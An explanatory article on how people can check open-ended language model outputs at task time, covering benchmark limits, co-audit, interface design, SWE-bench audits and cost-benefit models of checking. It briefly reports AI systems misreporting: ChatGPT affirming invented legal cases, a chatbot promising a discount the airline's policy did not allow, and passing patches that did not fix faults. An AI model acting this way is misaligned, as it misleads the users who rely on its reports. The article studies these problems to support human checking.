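# How people can check the open-ended outputs of language models while using them

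## What does it mean to check an output at task time?

Suppose two doctors each ask a large language model, a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, to summarize the same patient's record, which is several hundred pages of notes and laboratory results. The first doctor wants to know which chronic conditions the patient has. The second is about to prescribe an antibiotic and wants to know whether anything in the record makes that risky. Both receive the same one-page summary, which correctly lists the patient's diabetes and heart disease but leaves out a bad reaction to an antibiotic eleven years ago. Although every sentence in it is true, the summary gives the first doctor what they need but could lead the second to prescribe a drug that harms the patient.

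The outline of this case comes from *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, a working paper by two Harvard computer scientists, Doshi-Velez and Glassman. (Its citation line gives the year as 2018, which is left over from the publisher's template; its references run to October 2023.) It would often help if the second doctor told the model what she wanted the summary for. But Doshi-Velez and Glassman point out that a system has access to only part of a user's purpose, and that users may still be working out their purpose as they read. Even with a better request, if the summary mentions no drug reaction, the doctor cannot tell from the summary alone whether the patient never had one or the model left it out.

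What she needs is task-time validation: a check of this particular output, for her particular purpose, at the moment she is using the model.

### How a model writes a text

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token by a weighted random choice and adds it to the text, and the model computes again with the longer text as its input. One setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*, its probability at temperature *T* is

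$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model can continue "the patient has a history of" with only two words, "asthma" with probability 0.6 and "hypertension" with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the likelier word approaches 1, so at zero a model should, at least in theory, give the same output every time, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

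In practice, a model run twice on the same prompt at temperature zero often gives different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces these differences to rounding. Computers round their numbers, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. That order can depend on what else the machine is doing, because servers process many requests together in batches. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four fairly small models on single processors, put each test question in a batch with between one and fifteen others, and recorded how the token probabilities changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a small shift can change which one the model picks,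 and that changes the text everything afterwards builds on.

Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), attribute most of the variation in commercial services to changing load, because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. Providers also change their systems without notice, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). So the doctor may get a different summary today from the one a tester approved last month, even if she types the same request, and she probably won't realise it. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman object to giving judges chat windows, partly because these windows show one final answer and hide the noisy process behind it.

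### Who checks what, and when

Developers usually test a model before release on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score estimates how well the model performs on tasks of that kind. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that for open-ended work such as summaries, a bad result is a reason to doubt the model, but a good result does not justify confidence in it once people start to use it. Whatever the score, a doctor using the model still has to decide whether to accept or reject the particular output in front of her.

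If she accepts the summary with the missing reaction, she is over-relying on the AI, which means accepting an output that is wrong. She could also under-rely on it, or reject an output that is right, by throwing away a sound summary and spending the afternoon reading the whole record. People can over-rely on an output even after trying to check it. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes a lawyer who used the chatbot ChatGPT to write a court motion full of invented cases. He asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were, and the judge fined him.

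Neither a benchmark nor an audit of the whole system resolves the doctor's question. In an audit, an organisation examines whether it has built and deployed the system in line with its own ethical standards. Gordon and colleagues distinguish both from checking a single response. A hospital might rightly buy the summarising tool based on an audit, but the doctor would still have to decide about this patient.

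An automatic filter does work on single items, but without leaving the decision to the user. The same spam detector can be used either way. If the mail program moves a suspicious message to the spam folder, the recipient may never learn that the message came. If the program leaves it in the inbox with a "possible spam" tag, the recipient decides what to do with it. Doshi-Velez and Glassman count the tag as an early form of task-time validation, and they add two more familiar examples. A spelling checker underlines a doubtful word and suggests another, but leaves the text alone. A search engine goes further with a misspelled query. It searches for the corrected spelling, shows above the results which spelling it used, and offers the original as a link.

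These checks take a second or two because the person checking already knows what they wanted. The writer who sees a red underline knows which word she meant, and the searcher knows what he was looking for. But the doctor asked for a summary because she does not know what is in the record, so she has nothing to compare the summary with. ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), in which Doshi-Velez and Glassman put their case to government officials in Singapore, asks what the equivalent of the spelling underline would be for language models but does not answer the question.

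### The proposal to NIST

Doshi-Velez was already making the argument in 2023. Doshi-Velez, in *Validation with Large Generative Models*, a talk at a workshop on AI in health, said that much of the effort of validation must move from statistical checks in advance to human checks of particular outputs. In February 2024 the two researchers took the idea to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which had asked the public for advice on its duties under President Biden's executive order on AI. Doshi-Velez and Glassman (2024), in *Comment of Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena L. Glassman*, suggested that NIST develop requirements for the ways in which products help users check outputs, with different requirements for different uses:

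- For question answering, the model might have to give citations, such as links to web pages.
- For summaries, the interface might have to let the user see quickly what the summary left out.
- For ideas (their example is a request for baby names), the model might have to give sources and also expose plausible ideas that it did not suggest.

The comment also proposes that NIST first identify the common uses, then establish what information helps a person vet each kind of output, then develop ways to supply that information and get people to engage with it, and only then write requirements or best practices. It adds that because users have to validate every time, the check must usually be easy enough that they actually do it. This condition is harder to meet than the requirements themselves, since a company can add links to every answer without anyone clicking on them. The comment gives no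 evidence on how often people would.

The comment's other recommendation to NIST is for more benchmarks, on an open platform where marginalised communities could define their own tests of how well models handle their languages and cultures. Doshi-Velez and Glassman take a more radical position in the working paper, where they call evaluation by users on their own tasks the gold standard, above both benchmarks and user studies in which researchers assign the tasks.

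They do allow that enough testing and redesign might justify trust in the outputs for a very specific and repetitive use, such as summaries of clinical notes for one hospital department. This seems right, because a single department can fix both the type of document and the purpose of the summary, which removes the difference that separated the two doctors. The general argument depends on requests being varied, because the more they vary, the less any earlier test covers the next one.

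### Co-audit: the check as part of a cycle

At about the same time a group at Microsoft Research came to a similar position from the side of product design. Gordon and colleagues use "co-audit" for any checking of AI-generated content that a person does with the help of a tool, whether or not the tool itself uses AI; their own case study is a pair of tools for inspecting generated spreadsheet calculations. They describe work with a model as a cycle. The user has an intent and writes a prompt, the model generates a response, and the user audits the response against the intent. The audit can end in three ways:

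- The user is satisfied, and the cycle ends.
- The user finds a mistake, and either repairs it by hand or tries again with a new prompt.
- The user finds that the intent itself was mistaken, and revises it.

On this account, a mistake is any part of the response that does not match the user's intent, which includes more than factual errors. The same summary can therefore pass the first doctor's audit and fail the second's. A benchmark can't account for the last outcome, in which the user's intent changes, because its tasks stay fixed. For example, a doctor who learns from the summary that the patient's kidneys are failing may become more worried about the dose than the allergy, and then need a different summary from the one she asked for.

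Gordon and colleagues list eight dimensions along which the need for checking varies. The right-hand column applies them to the doctor who is about to prescribe.

| Dimension | What varies | The prescribing doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of detection | Whether an error shows at a glance or only on careful comparison | Hard: only the record shows the missing reaction |
| Cost of error | From trivial to catastrophic | Possibly the patient's life |
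| Frequency of audit | Every small output, or only milestones | Every new prescription |
| Definition of the solution | From one correct answer to many forms that people judge by taste | Many good summaries, but some facts must appear |
| User's expertise | Specialist or layperson | High in medicine, perhaps low in how models fail |
| Positioning | The role that designers give the AI, such as helper or coach | Helper |
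| Scale | How much output one person must check | Many patients a day |
| Collaboration | One checker or several | A pharmacist may look too |

The dimensions can conflict. Gordon and colleagues say that frequent checks need light tools that show only the essentials, like a spelling checker, while occasional checks can use dense ones. The doctor's check is frequent, has serious consequences if done wrong, and is hard to do at a glance, and the list gives a designer no way to decide which of these should take priority. Gordon and colleagues call the list preliminary, and it came out of a one-day internal workshop in May 2023, so it is better read as a set of questions to ask about a task than as a finding about how people check.

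Gordon and colleagues think co-audit is less clearly needed in exploratory and creative work, where no answer is definitely right, though they still see value in a critique. Doshi-Velez and Glassman, by contrast, make generating ideas one of their two main cases. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the examples each side has in mind. A weak plot idea does a novelist little harm. But Doshi-Velez and Glassman also mention citizens who ask for proposals on how to spend public money, where a neighbourhood may go without a crossing if the idea never reaches the list.

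### Noticing, judging and recovering

Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) argue in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* that an interface must help the doctor notice the choices an AI system has made, judge whether they suit her, and recover from those that do not. They observe that design guidelines already recommend easy ways to dismiss or edit an AI's output. These help with recovery, but the doctor can use them only on choices she has noticed.

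Users can miss a choice because the interface hides its result, as when a message goes to the spam folder or a summary omits a detail. They can also fail to notice a choice that is on the screen, or see it without understanding what changed. Some choices don't look like choices because the interface presents them as fact. People also see and understand some choices, such as new terms and conditions, but don't bother to consider them.

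To judge an output, a user needs context. Glassman and colleagues say she needs enough to form her own well-informed opinion in parallel with the AI. They also give a stricter version, in which the context is sufficient only if nothing further would change her mind. For a summary, the stricter version would require reading almost the whole document, so a practical tool will have to provide less context.

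Their best example is a search Glassman made herself to find out how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. Google's AI-generated answer gave rates of between 5.1% and 6.9% for several age brackets over 35, named its source, and matched what she already believed. A second automatic answer further down the page gave the same figures from the same site, which looked at a glance like independent confirmation. When she opened the source, she found that the figures covered only women using assisted reproduction, where clinics often transfer more than one embryo. Both answers had also omitted the rate for women under 35, which was higher still. The answers quoted the figures accurately, and the results page linked to the source that would have corrected her, but nothing on the page gave her a reason to click the link.

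Another search went better, largely by luck. When Glassman looked up the daily dose of folate in pregnancy, two extracted answers differed by a factor of ten. This discrepancy led her to check the sources, and she learned that the larger dose was for women at higher risk of a particular birth defect, a distinction she had not known to ask about. These two anecdotes from one expert user don't show how often such things happen, but they do separate the requirements clearly. In both searches, she could judge the figures once she had opened the page, and she could easily recover. The searches differed in whether anything prompted her to look.

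The prescribing doctor, too, could easily recover from the error by choosing another drug, but the summary gives her no sign that it omits the reaction. She could ask a second AI system to compare the summary with the record and list what is missing, and Glassman and colleagues accept that this might catch more problems. But the second system can also be confidently wrong, and its list is another output she would have to check.

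## Why can a benchmark score not tell a user whether this output is right?

Developers usually decide how far to trust a machine-learning system by testing it on held-out data, which are examples they didn't use to train it. Suppose a post office wants a program that reads handwritten digits. It picks 400 digits at random from its own mail, asks clerks to identify each one, and runs the program on them. If it reads 360 correctly, the post office can expect it to read about 90% of next month's digits correctly, give or take three percentage points.

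Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the quantity that such a test estimates as

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x, f(x))$$

Here *p(x)* is how often the input *x* occurs in use, *f(x)* is the system's output for it, and *t* is 1 if that output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate is sound if the test cases come from the same distribution as later use and someone can score each answer. Both conditions hold for the post office, and they can hold elsewhere too. Doshi-Velez and Glassman point out that anyone taking a digit reader to a new country could collect digits there and test it again.

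Even then, the result is an average. The post office learns that about one digit in ten will be wrong, but not which one. That is enough to decide whether to buy the program, but it doesn't help a clerk looking at one smudged digit. Neither condition holds for open-ended outputs such as summaries, so even the average may not apply to a particular user's work.

### Nobody can list what people will ask for

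Earlier programs for summarising text mostly dealt with one kind of document. News articles suited them well because many came with human-written bullet points or taglines. Developers could train a program on some of the articles, test it on the rest, and expect similar results on other articles of that kind. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that this stops working with language models, because people give the same model court filings, student feedback, meeting transcripts, public comments and clinical notes. Many of these uses have no large collection of good human summaries to test against. They also doubt that anyone could describe the full range of documents well enough to infer from the tested cases how a model will do on the rest.

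This may be somewhat too strong. A model that has summarised twenty kinds of document well will probably do well on a twenty-first, and we can expect this without a complete list of the kinds of document. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) severely criticise current benchmarks in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, but they accept that a score on one test set often predicts the score on a similar test set for the same task.

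It is hard to know which tasks count as similar for a language model. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) collects cases in which a model failed after a change that would not trouble a person. One model could reliably work out (9/5)*x* + 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)*x* + 31. Another correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote poems that broke it. Current models may well get both right, but a user still can't tell from a benchmark score whether her request is close enough to the tested ones for the score to apply.

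People also choose what to use a model for by seeing what it gets right, so the inputs depend on the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p(x)* in the formula with *h(x|f)*, the distribution of questions that people choose to ask the model *f*. Under this distribution, a better model can give its users worse results. For example, one model might answer every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else, while a second also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. Users of the first model learn its limits and ask it only arithmetic, so every answer they get is right. Users of the second conclude that it is good at mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers are wrong, even though the second model would do at least as well as the first on any fixed test.

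To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another, and asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. They trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds, and used its predictions in place of human beliefs to compare eight larger models.

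The comparison scores, from 0 to 1, how well people's expectations match what a model can do. When mistaken confidence and mistaken doubt counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. When confidence in a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, to represent users who rely on a model only if they are 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. This is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more, because the highest score on that measure was only 0.392 and the beliefs were BERT's predictions. It is better evidence that people expected too much of all eight models, because someone who gave every question an even chance would have scored 0.5 by the same formula.

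Many benchmarks also cover much less than they could have. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people base on it, for instance that a model can reason. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 12.3%, the designers took their questions only from datasets that were easy to get, and for another 27.0% they did so in part. Such questions can be unrepresentative in ways that nobody intended. For example, examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with when students sit a mathematics exam without calculators, so a model's score on that exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

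Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review excludes benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, and two experts coding the same article agreed only moderately. Designers could fix most of the faults it describes, for example by sampling at random from a defined set of tasks. Random sampling would make a benchmark a better guide to the tasks in that set, but it would not help with requests outside it.

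### The right answer depends on who is asking

Scoring a test also requires agreement on what is right. The two doctors in the earlier example would score the same summary differently. Doshi-Velez and Glassman give another example, a list of ideas for public works that a cyclist, a parent of school-age children and a long-distance commuter would each judge by their own needs. A benchmark designer could average many people's ratings, but the average reflects what a typical rater wants, which may differ from what the user wants.

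Most designers avoid this difficulty by asking questions with a fixed answer. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which software compares the model's answer with a stored one. Only 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching works for a multiple-choice exam but not for summaries, because two good summaries of the same record may have almost no sentences in common.

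A user might instead write down her own standards in advance and have software apply them to every output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals try this on outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was told to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks, has the user grade some outputs as good or bad, and keeps the checks that agree best with the grades.

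The participants kept changing their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to accept those in which most of the items were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could only work them out by grading.

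Participants also meant different things by the same words. All of them wanted a rule against hashtags. One meant that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not produce an entry for Nike at all, while another accepted the entry as long as the model dropped the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash sign in the output, and it matched only the second person's grades.

The study was small, with nine people who had up to 40 minutes each, and their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the participants were adapting their criteria to this model's outputs, and a different model could unsettle them again. The participants were also developers writing rules for many outputs, whereas the doctor has one to judge. Drift is fairly harmless for her because she can change her mind about what she wants while she reads, but a benchmark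 designer has to fix the scoring rule before the user has seen anything.

### From single claims to whole reports

Suppose a benchmark did cover a user's kind of question, scored it by her standards, and found that a model gets 95% of individual claims right. She now asks the model for a report that makes 40 factual claims. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the probability that the report contains no error is

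$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

At 99% accuracy per claim, the chance of an error-free report is about 67%. Raising that chance to 90% would require about 99.7% accuracy per claim.

| Accuracy per claim | 10 claims, no errors | 40 claims, no errors | 200 claims, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

In practice, errors often occur together. If a model confuses two patients with the same surname, it will get several facts wrong at once. Suppose the 40 claims fall into eight groups of five, and each group rests on one passage of the record, so its claims are either all right or all wrong. At 95% accuracy, the chance of an error-free report rises to 0.95 to the power of 8, or about 66%. If all 40 claims were right or wrong together, the chance would be 95%, and one report in twenty would be entirely wrong. The average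 is two errors per report in all these cases, but correlation concentrates the errors in fewer reports.

Whether errors are independent also affects how much a user learns from checking part of a report. If they are independent, and she checks five of the 40 claims and finds them all right, the chance that the other 35 are all right is still only 17%. If she knew that the claims came in groups of five that were either all right or all wrong, she could verify the whole report by checking one claim from each of the eight groups. She usually doesn't know how the claims are grouped, and a benchmark that scores questions one at a time doesn't measure this.

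### How far to trust a good or a bad score

According to Doshi-Velez and Glassman, a bad benchmark score can warn users about a model, but a good one doesn't assure them that its output is right. Programming is a good area in which to test this claim because people can run code to see whether it works, which they can't do with a summary.

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). Software then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the patch fixes the fault, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

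*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the results of these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch to a project.) Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five AI models and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR expressed every result as a share of that 68%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34%, for example, would get 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI patches was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches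 that passed the tests.

Some of these patches did not fix the fault or broke other code, so the tests had missed clear errors. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. Experienced maintainers also approved only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted, which suggests that correctness depends partly on the judge. METR attributes this partly to personal judgement, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

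METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is no longer among the strongest. But a person who assumed that code was ready to use because it passed the tests would have been wrong about half the time.

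A low score can also mislead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, the 82 flawed problems (59.4% of 138) make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above the 5% to 10% that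 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated.

These flaws make models look worse than they are, but the audit also found one that makes them look better. Models from three companies could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, which means their training data included those tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some of the tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The human reviewers picked insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks.

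So a bad score is a reason to look at the failures, and sometimes the test turns out to be at fault. A bad score is still somewhat more informative than a good one. A hospital that gets a bad result can look through the failed cases to find out what went wrong, but after a good result it has no list of the cases it didn't think to try.

### What testing in advance can achieve

The exception that Doshi-Velez and Glassman make for narrow, repetitive uses also applies outside hospitals. Ludwig and colleagues show how testing in advance can work for economists who use a model to label thousands of texts, such as sorting bills in the US Congress by policy topic. The researcher labels a small random sample by hand, compares these labels with the model's, and uses the differences to correct the result for the whole collection. Suppose the model labels 30% of 10,000 bills as health policy, and also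 30% of a random sample of 500. The researcher reads those 500 and finds that only 26% are about health policy. In the simplest case, she would correct her estimate for all 10,000 from 30% to 26%.

The corrected estimates are often more precise than those from the hand-labelled sample alone, so the model's imperfect labels are still useful. When Ludwig and colleagues tried different models and differently worded prompts on questions in finance and politics without this correction, the estimated effects changed in size and sometimes in sign.

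This works because the economist can sample at random from a fixed collection of bills, and because her own reading defines the right label. When both conditions hold, the arguments from coverage and from the user's purpose are much weaker, and she doesn't need to check every label. But the corrected total doesn't show which bills the model got wrong, so a politician's assistant who wanted to know about one bill would still have to read it.

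Saxon and colleagues want to extend advance testing by building each benchmark around a single setting. Their example is Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which promised a passenger a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian court held the airline liable. The researchers argue that general benchmarks could hardly have predicted this, but that the airline could have tested for it. The airline would write down its rules and have a second language model play difficult customers, such as a child pulling a prank or a panicked traveller stranded at an airport. Software would then check each reply against the rules. The test would generate new conversations each time, so a model could not memorise the answers.

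The same method might well have caught the fault in the doctor's summary. A hospital could require every summary to mention all recorded drug reactions and run the tool on thousands of test records. For serious needs that people can foresee, this is probably safer than relying on a busy doctor to notice a gap. But it covers only the needs someone thought to write down, and a tool that passes 999 tests in 1,000 will still sometimes fail a patient. Saxon and colleagues present the method as a proposal and say it depends on giving up general tests, so it would do little for someone who types an unusual request into a general-purpose chatbot.

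The remaining objection is that models have improved so much that these worries are out of date. OpenAI reports that the best models' score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The second figure needs some caution, because about 30% of the tasks are broken and a model can't score 80% without passing some of them. Still, a rise of that size probably reflects a large real gain.

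Raising accuracy per claim from 95% to 99.9% increases the chance of an error-free 40-claim report from 13% to 96%, which would be good enough for many everyday purposes. But people also give better models longer jobs, and at 99.9% accuracy nearly one in five 200-claim reports still contains an error. Gains on a benchmark may also overstate gains in use. In METR's study, the share of patches that maintainers would accept rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score. This difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best available at their release.

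A stronger model may also be better at guessing what a user needs, but it has little information to guess from if the doctor asks for a general summary in the morning and doesn't decide on the antibiotic until that afternoon.

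## When is checking worth its cost, and how is its success measured?

Since a benchmark score can't settle whether a particular output is right, the user has to decide each time whether to check it. Checking takes time, and people miss some of the errors they look for. They also sometimes reject an output that was right. A simple rule weighs these against each other. Checking pays when

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,r$$

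The left side is the expected gain from checking, where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the share of errors that checking catches, and *L* is the loss from a missed error. The right side is the expected cost, where *c* is the cost of the check itself, *f* is the share of correct outputs that the user wrongly rejects, and *r* is the cost of each such false alarm.

Suppose an analyst asks a model for short market reports, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious error. Checking a report takes her 5 minutes and catches 80% of these errors. Each error she doesn't catch loses her 400 minutes later. When she checks, she also wrongly doubts one in ten correct reports, which wastes 20 minutes each time. A check therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 400 = 16 minutes and takes an average of 5 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.9 minutes, so she should check. If a better model makes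 serious errors in only 1% of reports, the time saved falls to 3.2 minutes while the time spent stays at about 7, so she should skip the check. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 2.2%.

### Better models and skipped checks

As models improve, skipping the check becomes reasonable in more cases, but then nobody catches the errors that remain. Out of 1,000 reports from the 5% model, 50 are wrong, and the analyst catches 40 and misses 10. If she switches to a model that is wrong 2% of the time, checking is no longer worthwhile under the rule, so she passes on all 20 wrong reports, twice as many as before.

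She is still better off by her own estimate, because her expected loss per report falls from 10.9 minutes to 8. But this assumes that *L* includes everyone's losses. If her clients bear most of the losses from an error and she counts only her own, she will stop checking too early. The stakes matter just as much. If a missed error did 100 times as much harm, as a dangerous prescription easily could, checking would be worthwhile even at an error rate of one in a thousand.

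Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. If a tool cut the analyst's checking time from five minutes to one, the total time lost to each check would fall to about 3 minutes, and checking would be just worthwhile at an error rate of 1%.

She also needs to know *p* for her kind of report. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard statistical formula to this problem. By that formula, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below her break-even point, she would have to check 137 similar reports thoroughly and find no errors.

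The rule treats a check as all or nothing, but people can also choose how long to look. In Lijo's model, the chance of having found an error after *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. The user should continue as long as another minute of checking is expected to save more than a minute of later work, which gives a best checking time of

$$V^* = k \ln\frac{pL}{k}$$

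or zero if that number is negative. Here *L* is the loss that the user avoids by finding the error now, after subtracting the time to fix it. In Lijo's example *k* is 5 minutes and *L* is 590. The user should then check for about nine minutes at an error rate of 5%, for under a minute at 1%, and not at all below 0.85%. As long as she checks at all, the share of outputs with an undetected error stays at 0.85% however good the model is, so a better model saves her time but doesn't make her work more accurate. This exact result depends on the assumed formula for finding errors, and Lijo reports that it fails under other plausible ones.

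Users lose time when they misjudge how reliable a model is. In the same example, someone who checks a frequently wrong model as if it were ten times more reliable saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the time later spent on the extra errors is included. Someone who treats it as ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the effect of too much trust using AI reviewers rather than people. When he told a reviewer that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

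### Over-reliance as a response to effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance depends on how people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Earlier researchers had often attributed it to cognitive bias or misplaced trust. The paper reports five studies with 731 online workers. Most of them had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw an explanation, which was a path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

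The drawn path had no clear effect on over-reliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted one in the medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. When the researchers gave the path as a list of written directions, people over-relied more than with the drawn path, and about as much as with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

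People also over-relied less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. This supports the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, because a bonus probably wouldn't reduce a bias that people can't help. But the explanations in these mazes always exposed the error, which real explanations often don't, and each maze had a single right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to open-ended outputs.

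Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use a similar idea to explain earlier experiments. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer more easily than they could do the task themselves. They count a result as an improvement if a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Of the 29 results they list, five involved explanations that made verification possible, and the pair did better in all five. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people had done just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public.

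### Is checking easier than doing the task?

People often defend using AI by saying that checking work is easier than producing it. This is true of a maze, where finding the way out may mean trying many dead ends but checking a proposed path only means following it. Fok and Weld compare this case with NP-complete problems in computer science, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take exponentially long, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection once.

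A small change to the question can remove this advantage. A path that crosses a wall is invalid, but the maze may still have a way out. If people ask which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one doesn't rule out a shorter path to another. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Some answers can't be checked at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An AI can list the facts behind its prediction, but those facts won't show whether it is right.

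The claim also fails for many omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) compares two errors in legal drafts. A lawyer can discover that a cited case doesn't exist by looking it up in a database. But if the draft leaves out a ruling that binds the court, nothing in the text shows that it's missing, and the paper concludes that the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. That holds for omissions the lawyer wouldn't think to look for, but someone who knows what might be missing can look for that one thing. The prescribing doctor, for example, can search the record for drug reactions without summarising it all again.

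Public defenders have the same problem with video. If an AI system finds a useful moment in police footage, the lawyer can check it by watching that moment. If the system finds nothing, she can confirm this only by watching hours of footage. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) points out that this defeats the purpose of using the system. So checking tends to take little work when a claim points to its evidence, and much more when the claim is that nothing is missing or that nothing better exists.

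### Measuring whether a check works

Researchers use several measures of success, which can give conflicting results. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that people accept, right or wrong. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that people catch. In many studies, researchers also record how long people take and ask them how confident they are or how much they trust the AI.

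The table applies these measures to the analyst's 1,000 reports from the 5% model.

| Measure | She accepts everything | She checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of her decisions | 95% | 89.5% |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 86.5% |
| Error detection rate | 0% | 80% |
| Time spent checking | 0 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
| Total cost, including missed errors and false alarms | 20,000 minutes | 10,900 minutes |

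Accuracy understates the value of checking here because it gives every decision equal weight, although a missed error is twenty times as bad as a false alarm. The checker catches 40 errors but wrongly rejects 95 good reports, so checking lowers accuracy.

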